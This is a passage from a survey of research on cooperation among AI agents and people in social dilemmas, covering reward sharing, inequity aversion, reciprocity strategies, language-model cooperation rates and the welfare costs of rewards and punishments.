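Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a game's "symmetrical self-interest level" as the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, if cooperation is to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. In the linear public goods game, this level is r/n, the multiplier divided by the number of players. With a multiplier of 2, players can keep half their payoffs in a group of four but only 2% in a group of 100. The drop mostly reflects the number of people sharing the rest. Relative to their own payoff, the weight players put on each other person's payoff has to rise only from 1/3 to just under 1/2.

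When players affect only some of the others, sharing equally with everyone can give away more than necessary. Suppose four players sit in a ring, and each can give up 1 point so that the next player gains 3. If they share equally with everyone, each can keep at most half of its payoff before helping becomes a net loss. If they share only with the player who helps them, each can keep three quarters. A player who helps then loses 0.75 points from the share it keeps and gets back a quarter of the next player's 3 points, which is also 0.75. The limit is three quarters for a ring of any size.

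The "general self-interest level" allows for such arrangements. It is the largest share that every player can be sure of keeping when payoffs may go to anyone in any proportion. Willis and colleagues find it with a linear program that maximises the smallest share any player keeps, on condition that nobody can gain by defecting, whatever the others choose. In the four-player public goods game, the level is still one half, because every player affects all the others equally.

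The number of conditions grows from 32 for four players to more than a million for 17. In one test game, the program took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17, with each extra player roughly tripling the time. The method is therefore practical only for small groups or games with a simple structure.

Exchanging payoffs also doesn't always settle who should cooperate when the group needs only some contributions. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total payoff is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If everyone keeps 3/5 of their own payoff, any pair of cooperators is stable, but the players still have to agree on a pair. An unequal exchange can settle on one pair by making each player's role their best option regardless of what the others do, but each player can then keep only 3/11 of their own payoff.

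### Agents that respond to unequal payoffs

In the linear public goods game, an agent that puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs has the same incentive to contribute whether or not they do. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a reward that depends on how the agent compares with the others. They took it from a model of human behaviour in economics:

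Uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which agent i is ahead).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own payoff. Both averages are over all the other players, counting as zero anyone who isn't ahead (in one average) or behind (in the other). The researchers loosely describe α and β as measures of envy and guilt, respectively.

In the four-player game, if the other three contribute, a free-rider gets 1.5 points and they get 0.5 each, so its training reward is 1.5 − β. If it contributes too, everyone gets 1, so contributing earns it a higher training reward if β is above 0.5. An agent that contributes alone gets −0.5 while the others get 0.5 each, for a training reward of −0.5 − α, so it would do better to keep its point. This reward encourages something close to reciprocity, because the agent's incentive to cooperate depends on what the others do.

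Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two simulated landscapes. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but waste gradually builds up in a separate area and stops apples from growing. Agents can clean up the waste but earn nothing directly for doing so. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents could also fine one another in both landscapes. Because rewards arrived at different times, the researchers compared running totals that gave progressively less weight to older rewards.

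Agents trained only on their own payoffs did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, guilt increased both cleaning and the group's total payoff if enough agents had it, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt produced only a small improvement even when all five agents had it. Envy produced a much larger one, and a single envious agent was enough, because that agent fined others when they took too much.

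These rewards affect what agents can learn as well as which behaviour is rewarded. The damage from over-harvesting appears long after an agent picks the apples, so the two are hard to connect. An agent penalised for being ahead of others receives that penalty almost immediately. According to Hughes and colleagues, this early signal makes credit assignment easier, while optimising the group's reward alone is ineffective because of lazy agents.

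Kevin McKee and colleagues (2020) based agents' rewards on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own payoffs against those of others. Researchers often express it as an angle, with 0° for someone who values only their own payoff and 45° for someone who weighs it equally with the average payoff of others. The break-even point in the public goods game, where each player keeps half, corresponds to 45°. McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target angle and penalised it when the actual rewards departed from that target. They compared mixed populations with ones in which every agent had the same orientation. Willis and colleagues summarise the result as some evidence that mixed populations achieve more equal payoffs.

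### Why slightly selfish agents can earn more

Radke and colleagues tested whether partly selfish agents could outperform agents that shared their reward completely. They gave each agent a "credo", three weights that add up to 1 and apply to its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole group's average reward. They trained six agents in Cleanup, divided into three teams of two, and ran each of 21 credos eight times. All six agents had the same credo in any one run.

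Agents that valued only their own reward earned the least. Those that valued only the group average earned 230.3 per agent in each episode. Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group average earned 305.5, or 33% more. Agents that put 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on their team's average earned 299.4. With 0.4 on their own reward and 0.6 on their team's average, agents earned only 249.8, and too few of them cleaned.

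The difference came from how the agents divided the work. In a typical run, four agents cleaned and two picked apples when rewards were fully shared, while two cleaned and four picked when agents were slightly selfish. Under full sharing, every apple added one sixth of a point to each agent's training reward, whoever picked it, so a cleaner had little reason to try picking. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, an agent gained a third of a point from an apple it picked itself and 0.13 from an apple another agent picked. The two cleaners still gained enough from the pickers' apples to make cleaning worthwhile.

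Cleaning is the cooperative act in this game, so the slightly selfish group earned more with fewer cooperators. Agents that could learn perfectly from the group's total would also have found this better division of work, because it produced a higher total, so the result isn't evidence against maximising the total. Radke and colleagues suggest that the agents failed to find it because credit assignment becomes harder as more of them share a reward, and a selfish component gives each agent a clearer signal.

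The typical runs also don't exactly match the averages. The researchers report that each of the four pickers collected about 600 apples, which would give a mean of 400 per agent, well above the average of 305.5.

The high equality reported for the successful groups was measured using the training rewards, which the agents had already shared. Agents trained on the group average are perfectly equal by this measure, even if some never pick an apple. If apples are the actual payoff and the pickers collect equal numbers, the Gini coefficient is 0.67 with two pickers and 0.33 with four. Measured by apples, the slightly selfish group was more equal.

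In the simpler donation game, full sharing already produced the highest possible payoff, so selfishness could not improve on it. Agents trained only on their team's average reward learned to cooperate in five of nine settings, often with members of other teams as well, although by the researchers' analysis they should have defected in eight. They therefore helped outsiders partly because they had learned imperfectly, and agents that learned better might have stopped helping them.

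In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), Radke, Larson and colleagues went on to study how the size of a reward-sharing team affects learning. They found that adding teammates can help at first. An agent working alone in Cleanup gets no reward while it cleans, but if a teammate is picking apples at the same time, the cleaner immediately receives a share of the reward. As the team grows, however, each member's actions affect the average reward less, and the researchers prove that the information this reward carries about the team's actions approaches zero.

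Their experiments showed the same rise and fall. In a simple game with four locations, a single agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 67%, while further teammates brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, teams of two or four did best. In a team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river and two picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them covered the same stretch. Some of the decline in larger teams may come from more agents sharing one orchard, but the duplicated work suggests that larger teams also learned less effective roles.

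The best mixture of selfish and shared reward therefore depends on the task, the size of the group and the learning method. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), proposes that agents themselves adjust the weights on the two kinds of reward.

### When some members are people

All these training methods require the designer to control how the members learn. Value decomposition, for example, requires access to the agents' learning algorithms and a separate training phase. In a hybrid group, the designer can control how the AI agents learn but not how the people do.

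Suppose two people and two AI agents play the four-player public goods game. The designer trains the agents on the group's total, so both agents contribute. If the people care only about their own payoffs, they free-ride. Each person gets 1 point, each agent gets 0, and the total is 2. A person who started contributing would raise the total to 3 but reduce their own payoff from 1 to 0.5. Training the agents increases the total but doesn't change the people's incentive to free-ride, and people may learn to exploit agents that value their payoffs.

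The agents could change the people's incentives by giving them some of what they earn. When a person contributes, each agent gains 0.5 points. If the two agents give all their payoffs to the two people in equal shares, a contributor loses 0.5 from contributing but gets 0.5 back from the agents, and breaks even. With three agents and one person, each agent would need to give only a third of its payoff for the person to break even. With one agent and three people, the agent could help at most one person break even, even if it gave away everything it earned.

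This would work only if everyone values the same currency equally, can make binding commitments and acts rationally on the resulting incentives, which are the conditions Willis and colleagues set for exchanging payoffs. People may not act rationally on those incentives, and if the agents' points cannot be exchanged for anything people value, transferring them gives nobody a reason to contribute.

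## Unconditional help and conditional cooperation

An AI agent can also influence its partners without sharing its payoff, by helping only those who help it. Conditional cooperators do this, but an agent that maximises the group's total payoff may learn to help everybody, including people who never help.

### How maximising the total leads to unconditional help

In the donation game, each act of help adds b − c to the total payoff whether or not the partner cooperates, so an agent that maximizes only the current round's total will help every time. A partner who cares only about their own payoff then does best by defecting, like the person who stopped helping in the opening case.

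With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that cares only about its own payoff saves 1 point by withholding help from a defector, whereas an agent that cares about the total payoff loses 2. Maximising group reward therefore weakens the incentive to respond to defection by withholding help.

### When a partner gains by cooperating

If the agent plays tit-for-tat instead, a partner who values later rounds enough gains by helping. In the earlier example with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for γ was one third. The general condition is

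γ ≥ c/b.

A partner who always cooperates gets b − c every round, worth (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total. A partner who always defects gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if γ ≥ c/b.

The discount factor γ can also stand for the probability that the two players will meet again. A threshold of one third then means that the players must meet at least 1.5 times on average. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, the probability must be at least 5/6, which means an average of at least six meetings. The argument assumes that neither player knows which round will be the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

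### When withholding help raises the total

The condition γ ≥ c/b gives the partner a reason to respond to conditional help. An agent that maximises the total also needs a reason to withhold help, because doing so for one round costs the group b − c. Suppose that, with probability q, withholding once persuades a persistent defector to help for the next L rounds. The agent would have helped in those rounds anyway, so the expected gain is qL(b − c), all of it from the partner's help. Withholding therefore raises the expected total if

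qL > 1.

The costs and benefits cancel out. If withholding help has a one-in-ten chance of working, the partner has to help for more than ten rounds afterwards to make it worthwhile. If the agent has to withhold for m rounds to have the same chance, qL must exceed m, where q is the chance that withholding works and L is the number of rounds the partner then helps.

Discounting makes the condition stricter. If a persuaded partner would cooperate forever, withholding help once is worthwhile when γ > 1/(1 + q), so γ must be above 1/2 even if withholding is certain to persuade the partner. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner with a γ of 0.4 would respond to tit-for-tat, but an agent maximising the total reward with the same γ would not use it.

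In the opening case, switching to unconditional help raised the daily total from 4 points to 8. Keeping the old agent for one more day would have lost 4 points, but if it had persuaded the other three people to cooperate, the daily total would have risen to 16, which is 8 more than under the new agent. Waiting would have been worthwhile if the probability of persuading them, multiplied by the number of days their cooperation lasted, was above one half. This threshold is below 1 because the old agent also kept the help of the one person who was already cooperating.

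A far-sighted maximiser will reciprocate if it expects its partners to respond for long enough. It must also stay willing to withhold help, because a partner who notices that help has become unconditional has no reason to keep cooperating.

Group reward therefore erodes reciprocity only under certain conditions. An agent that ignores later rounds, or treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, may help unconditionally even though withholding help would raise the total, a mistake that better learning would correct. But if qL is below 1, perhaps because the partners will soon part, unconditional help gives the larger total, and a designer who wants reciprocity has to accept a smaller total.

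### Building conditional cooperation into learning agents

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) presents a conditional cooperator for games in which cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single choice. In one of these games, Coins, each player has a colour, and the two players move around a small board collecting coins of both colours. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest when both collect only their own colour.

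Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs learned to leave each other's coins alone, while agents trained on their own payoffs took every coin. Training both agents on the sum doesn't prepare either for a selfish partner, because neither meets one during training.

Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two behaviours. Their agent starts with the cooperative one. Whenever its partner makes a move that departs from the cooperative behaviour, the agent simulates the game with and without that move to estimate how much the partner gained. Once the total of these gains exceeds a threshold, the agent behaves selfishly until the partner has lost more than it gained, then cooperates again.

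They prove that, without errors, a partner does best by cooperating with such an agent if mutual cooperation is sufficiently better than mutual defection. In the donation game, this condition is (b − c)/(1 − γ) > c/γ, which simplifies to γ > c/b.

The table shows average results in Coins. The last column gives the partner's score from cooperating minus its score from being selfish.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish agent, relative to a selfish agent's score there | Partner's gain from cooperating |
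|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Trained on its own payoff | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Conditional | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The agent trained on the sum did best with a copy of itself, but its partner could earn 41 more points by being selfish. A partner of the conditional agent earned 33 more points by cooperating. A modified version of the video game Pong produced the same pattern.

The researchers then trained new agents to maximize their own payoffs in Coins against each of the three agents. The new agents learned to exploit the agent trained on the sum of payoffs and to cooperate with the conditional one. This supports the argument that unconditional help teaches a self-interested partner to defect, but the researchers could not get this kind of training to work in Pong.

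How an agent detects defection also matters. An alternative agent that permanently stopped cooperating after any unexpected move scored only 2 with a copy of itself in Coins, no better than a selfish agent. This happened because it mistook harmless variations in how its partner cooperated for defection. Measuring what the partner gained avoids this problem but requires a way to simulate the game.

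### Learning how partners respond

Other methods, called opponent shaping, let agents learn when to withhold help by accounting for how their partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an early method, LOLA, in which an agent's training includes the effect of its actions on its partner's next learning step. LOLA requires knowledge of how the partner learns, relies on noisy calculations and accounts for only immediate effects. A later method, M-FOS, optimises for longer-term effects on the partner's learning.

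A recent method, Advantage Alignment, resembles reciprocity more directly. It uses each action's "advantage", which is how much better the action is for an agent than its average behaviour in that situation, including later rewards. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is

adjusted advantage = own advantage + λγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage),

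where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose λγ is 0.5, and helping now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the adjusted advantage of helping is 0.5, so training makes helping more likely. If they add up to −1, it is −2.5, and training makes helping less likely. The method also works with more than two agents.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary training with several agents pushed language models towards greedy play in every social dilemma tested. The researchers therefore used Advantage Alignment to train strategies meant to be both cooperative and hard to exploit.

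Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without building in any account of how the partner learns. Each agent trained on its own reward, playing a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. In half the games the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it followed a randomly chosen rule for picking each move based on the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they faced. Two different training methods led to cooperation.

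The researchers explain this in stages, each of which they reproduced separately. Agents that meet many kinds of partner learn to adapt during a game. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner pushes them to cooperate more while keeping most of the gains for itself. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, which training then reinforces.

Agents that were told what kind of partner they faced, or that trained only against other learning agents, ended up defecting. In this experiment, cooperation therefore came from varied and unidentified partners, without any shared reward. The evidence comes from small networks playing a two-player game, so it's unclear how well the method would work in larger groups.

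### Samaritan and Discriminatory AI

People who meet only once can't reciprocate directly, but AI agents may still influence how they behave. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), Booker, Miranda and colleagues modelled people who play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with one another and with AI agents. "Samaritan" AI helps everyone, while "Discriminatory" AI recognises cooperators and helps only them.

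People in the model change their behaviour by imitation. Each time, one person compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population and copies that member's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how far ahead the other member is. The selection intensity, β, sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at high values people almost always copy only those who are doing better.

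Samaritan AI helps cooperators and defectors alike, so it doesn't reduce the payoff advantage of defecting. It spreads cooperation by giving people more cooperators to copy. Discriminatory AI helps cooperators and defects against defectors, which makes cooperation more profitable but gives defectors no example to follow.

These effects lead to different thresholds. In a very large population playing the donation game, if a fraction a is Discriminatory AI, cooperators earn ab − c more than defectors. Cooperators therefore do better if a > c/b. This is the same threshold as for the discount factor, with the chance of meeting a conditional agent replacing the chance of meeting the same partner again.

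With Samaritan AI, the model's equations imply that everyone ends up cooperating if a > 1 − e^(−βc). Booker and colleagues give a different simplified threshold, but it doesn't follow from their general formula. The table shows the share of AI needed for all the people to cooperate when b = 3 and c = 1, if some cooperate at first.

| Selection intensity β | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
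| 0.1 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 33% |

The researchers' calculations for a population of 100 people follow the same pattern. Samaritan AI produced more cooperation under weak selection, even with fewer agents, and Discriminatory AI did better under strong selection. In simulations where people interacted only with their neighbours on a grid or network, Samaritan AI worked well under weak selection but barely prevented complete defection under strong selection.

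A group with too few Discriminatory agents can be worse off than one with the same number of Samaritan agents. When AI makes up a quarter of the population and β is 5, almost no people cooperate, whichever type of AI is present. But people still receive help from Samaritan AI in about a quarter of their encounters, so the group's total reward is higher with Samaritan AI.

The model assumes that AI can perfectly distinguish cooperators from defectors and that people copy AI as readily as they copy one another. Samaritan AI would lose much of its effect if people exploited its help instead of following its example.

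### Fair offers in the Ultimatum Game

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compares similar types of AI in the Ultimatum Game, where a proposer offers part of a sum to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the sum as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every accepted offer produces the same total, so an agent that maximised the total in each round would accept even a very unfair one.

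In the model, 100 people are always proposers and another 100 are always receivers. Proposers offer half the sum or a tenth of it. Strict receivers refuse offers of a tenth, while lenient ones accept them. People copy others in the same role, as in the previous model.

The researchers tested unconditional proposers that always offer half, strict receivers, and Discriminatory proposers that offer half only to strict receivers. Under weak selection, adding a single strict AI receiver made fairness the usual outcome among both groups of people. Under very strong selection (β = 100), many more AI agents were needed.

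The table shows the critical numbers of AI agents that the researchers report for β = 100. For comparison, the last column gives the number needed to make fair behaviour more profitable when all the people start by making and accepting low offers.

| AI added | Reported critical number | Number that makes fairness more profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional proposers | No number worked | None |
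| Strict receivers | 58 | 81 |
| Discriminatory proposers | About 8 | 26 |

The payoffs explain the ranking. Unconditional proposers give lenient and strict receivers the same offer, so nobody gains by becoming strict. Strict AI receivers make low offers less profitable for human proposers. Discriminatory proposers reward strict human receivers, and as more receivers become strict, human proposers have to offer more.

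The exact critical numbers reported deserve less weight because they depend on events that would never happen in practice. With 58 strict AI receivers, a human proposer still earns more on average from low offers (0.57) than from fair ones (0.50). By the model's formula, the chance that fair offers would spread from one person to all 100 while human receivers remained lenient is about 1 in 10²⁹⁹.

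The effect of Discriminatory proposers also depended on the payoffs. Across many combinations of payoffs, selection intensities and numbers of agents, fairness was nearly certain in about 50% of cases with Discriminatory proposers and in 88% with unconditional AI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the unconditional AI included up to 100 agents in each role, while the Discriminatory AI were all proposers.

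### Q-learning algorithms and people

Learning algorithms often fail to cooperate even when conditional cooperation would benefit them. When Kasberger and colleagues used the standard training settings, people cooperated more than the Q-learning agents in all 12 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version, a γ of at least 0.4 gave players a reason to cooperate with a partner who would stop cooperating after a defection. The actual value was 0.75, yet the algorithms cooperated only 0.35% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

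Algorithms that explored much more during training cooperated more when cooperation was especially rewarding. With γ = 0.95 and the two higher payoffs for mutual cooperation, they cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people did. In most other versions, the extra exploration did not increase cooperation and sometimes reduced it.

People and algorithms also reciprocated differently. When cooperation was most attractive, 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies were versions of tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which stops cooperating after a defection. Many algorithms instead learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round. Two such algorithms alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each cooperates half the time. When the researchers trained the algorithms in larger groups with changing partners, this strategy disappeared and grim trigger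 became the main cooperative strategy. So the strategy an algorithm learns depends partly on how its designers match it with partners during training.

### Language models in repeated games

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the early language models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person in 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. More recent models vary widely in how much they cooperate.

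*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the game. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

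Affonso also reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Both are small models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline doesn't apply to all OpenAI models. Cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google models.

The models' behavior in the last of the ten rounds helps explain these rates, because nobody can punish a defection there. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. This suggests that Gemini cooperated for the sake of future rounds. Claude's cooperation could reflect a preference for cooperating, but Affonso notes that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

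Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that all six recent models they tested consistently defected in one-shot games, where players have no later rounds to consider. This happened with or without explicit reasoning. They then tried four ways to make cooperation worthwhile: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting players delegate their moves to a mediator, and allowing contracts that promised payments for particular moves. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed.

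Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher individual payoffs became more common. Under these arrangements, this selection increased cooperation. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, so a large part of their cooperation depended on the arrangements and might not last without them.

Agents also need to remember how others acted in order to reciprocate. However, *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that giving language-model agents a longer history of past play reduced cooperation in some models but not others.

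### Language models in public goods games

Reciprocity is harder in groups, because a player who stops contributing in response to one free-rider also hurts those who contributed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that the public goods game remained the hardest test of cooperation even when language models were told how similar the other players were to them. Two of the models, DeepSeek and Gemma, never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

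Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to respond to individual free-riders. Groups of seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a pot that grew by 60%. Agents could also join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another.

The table shows average contributions and how often agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

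| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are worse at cooperating. The two o1 models fit this conclusion, but o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased. The reasoning and non-reasoning models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. All these models are now old, and Affonso's finding that the developer matters more than reasoning ability suggests the result may not apply to newer models.

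Llama agents contributed 5 tokens more per round than GPT-4o agents but earned less, at 46.8 tokens per round compared with 48.1. Punishment may explain the difference in earnings, since each token an agent spent on it took three from the punished agent.

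## The cost of rewards and punishments that raise cooperation

Punishing free-riders can raise contributions and still leave the group poorer, because the punisher and the punished both lose. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, each token an agent spent on punishment cost the group four tokens in total, while each contributed token added only 0.6. Each token spent on punishment therefore had to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens before the group gained anything.

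Rewards don't destroy value in this way, because if one member gives up a token and another receives one, the total stays the same. But rewards do have a cost when some of the money is lost in the transfer, and the cost rises as more people earn them.

### Rewards and punishments between members

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, compared the two kinds of incentive in a model of 50 players who play a one-shot donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Players imitate one another with selection intensity β, as in Booker and colleagues' model, and occasionally one switches to another strategy at random (mutation). Han and colleagues calculated how much time the population spends in each mixture of strategies, then used this to calculate the average cooperation rate and payoff.

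In the first version, the incentives come out of the players' own payoffs. Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest cooperate and then either punish a partner who defected or reward one who cooperated. The table shows the results when an incentive takes 1 point from the giver and raises or lowers the partner's payoff by 3.

| Meeting | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Total | Total without the incentive |
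|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher and defector | −2 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Punisher and cooperator | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rewarder and defector | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewarder and cooperator | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Two rewarders | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Punishment limits defectors better than reward does. A defector normally earns 3 points more than the cooperator it meets, but only 1 point more than a punisher. Rewarding does not reduce the 3-point gap, and a rewarder also earns less than cooperators who accept rewards without giving any.

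In most of the cases Han and colleagues tested, peer punishment produced more cooperation than peer reward, especially when selection was weak and incentives had a large effect relative to what players gave up to use them. But peer reward usually produced higher welfare. As incentives became more powerful, welfare generally rose under reward and usually fell under punishment. When selection was very weak (β = 0.001), payoffs influenced players so little that about two thirds cooperated even when incentives had no effect, because two of the three strategies cooperate. Stronger punishment then changes almost nobody's behaviour and only destroys more of the players' payoffs.

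Part of reward's advantage comes from how the model defines it. A rewarder gives up 1 point so that a partner gains 3, which is itself a donation game on better terms than the original. Rewarders therefore raise the total payoff even if nobody else changes strategy, and the model's cooperation rate doesn't count rewards. The model also leaves out players who punish cooperators, and including them would make punishment look worse.

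### Incentives from an outside institution

In the second version, an institution outside the game rewards every cooperator or fines every defector. It must spend θ/a to change a player's payoff by θ, where a is the efficiency of the incentive. At an efficiency of 0.7, it must spend 10 points to give a reward of 7. Social welfare is again net of this spending.

A reward of θ and a fine of θ change the difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs equally, so they lead to the same level of cooperation. But Han and colleagues found that reward gave positive welfare under a much wider range of conditions than punishment, which did so only when its efficiency was above 2. Welfare also wasn't always highest when cooperation was highest. It peaked when about 50% of players cooperated for rewards with an efficiency of 0.7, and about 80% for fines with an efficiency of 3.

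A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why the last few cooperators can cost more than they are worth. If mutations are very rare, the population almost always consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, and the cooperation level ω is the share of time it spends as cooperators. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, give a formula for the incentive needed to reach a chosen level. With b = 2, c = 1, 50 players and β = 0.1, it becomes

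θ = ln(ω/(1 − ω))/4.9 + 1.04.

The 1.04 is how much more defectors earn than cooperators without incentives. An incentive of that size makes the two strategies equally profitable and gives 50% cooperation. More cooperation requires a larger incentive, and the logarithm grows without limit as ω approaches 100%.

When everyone cooperates, each player gains 1 point from the game. If rewards have an efficiency of 0.7, the institution spends θ/0.7 to give each cooperator a reward of θ, and 0.43θ is lost. Welfare per head is then ω(1 − 0.43θ), where ω is the share of players who cooperate. If fines have the same efficiency, the institution spends θ/0.7 to fine each defector θ. Both amounts are lost, so welfare per head is ω − 2.43θ(1 − ω).

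| Cooperation level | Incentive needed (θ) | Welfare per head with rewards | Welfare per head with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 | 0.28 | −0.76 |
| 80% | 1.32 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 1.49 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

With rewards, welfare is highest at about 80% cooperation. Raising cooperation from 80% to 99% takes a reward 50% larger, which the institution must pay to every cooperator, including those who would have cooperated for less. At about 99.8%, the losses use up everything that cooperation produces.

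As cooperation rises from 80% to 99%, welfare falls by more than half, but a designer who looked only at the players' payoffs would miss the loss. The payoff per head rises from 1.9 to 2.9 because it counts rewards as income and ignores what they cost.

In the full model, mutation keeps the population mixed part of the time, so a reward large enough to favour cooperation produces somewhat less of it than this calculation predicts. At the paper's mutation rate of 0.001, a rough calculation puts the best level of cooperation under rewards at about 75%. The simplified formula still gives 69% cooperation at a reward of about 1.2, whereas Han and colleagues report 50%. The exact location of the peak matters little, though, because welfare in the simplified version stays between 0.33 and 0.35 from 70% to 90% cooperation.

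The results for fines are harder to reconcile. In the simplified calculation, small fines reduce welfare the most because the institution keeps fining people who keep defecting. Large fines cost almost nothing because hardly anyone is left to fine. Mutation steadily adds a few new defectors, but not enough to make welfare negative at an efficiency of 0.7 or to produce a peak at 80% cooperation when the efficiency is 3. The model therefore supports the claim that rewards can be too large more strongly than the claim that they are generally better than fines.

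### When the best incentive is none

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* extends this work by proving that the best incentive is either zero or close to the amount that cancels the defectors' advantage, which is 1.04 in the example. Under weak selection, players hardly respond to payoffs, so inefficient incentives waste money and the best choice is zero. As selection becomes stronger, the best incentive jumps from zero to near the cancelling amount, then moves closer to it.

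A reward can also be too inefficient to be worthwhile under strong selection. In a large population, cancelling the defectors' advantage means delivering c to each cooperator at a cost of c/a. The amount lost on the way is smaller than the gain from cooperation, b − c, only if

a > c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the institution must deliver more than half of what it spends. Nguyen and colleagues give the exact condition for smaller populations, and with 50 players the threshold is 51%.

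If the efficiency a is above 1, a cooperator receives more than one point for each point the institution spends. Nguyen and colleagues found that welfare then rises without limit as rewards grow. Since the players are already cooperating, the additional welfare comes from the payments themselves, and the institution could raise welfare as much by paying people regardless of what they do. An efficiency above 1 makes sense only when the institution provides something worth more to the recipient than it costs to supply, and probably only up to a certain amount.

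*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* also compares the two incentives when they have the same effect on a player's payoff. If they are equally efficient, reward gives higher welfare whenever

a ≥ (N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H),

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 50 players, the threshold is only about 0.1. When the efficiencies differ, a sufficiently efficient fine can win. In an example with 100 players, b = 5 and c = 0.2, rewards with an efficiency of 0.3 always beat fines with an efficiency of 0.45, but not always fines with an efficiency of 0.6.

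This comparison favours rewards because it adds up welfare only over periods when the population contains both cooperators and defectors. It leaves out periods when everyone cooperates, which is when rewards cost the most and fines cost nothing. The table above includes those periods, and fines do better in it at 90% cooperation or more. This result therefore deserves little weight from an institution that expects to keep a group cooperating for a long time.

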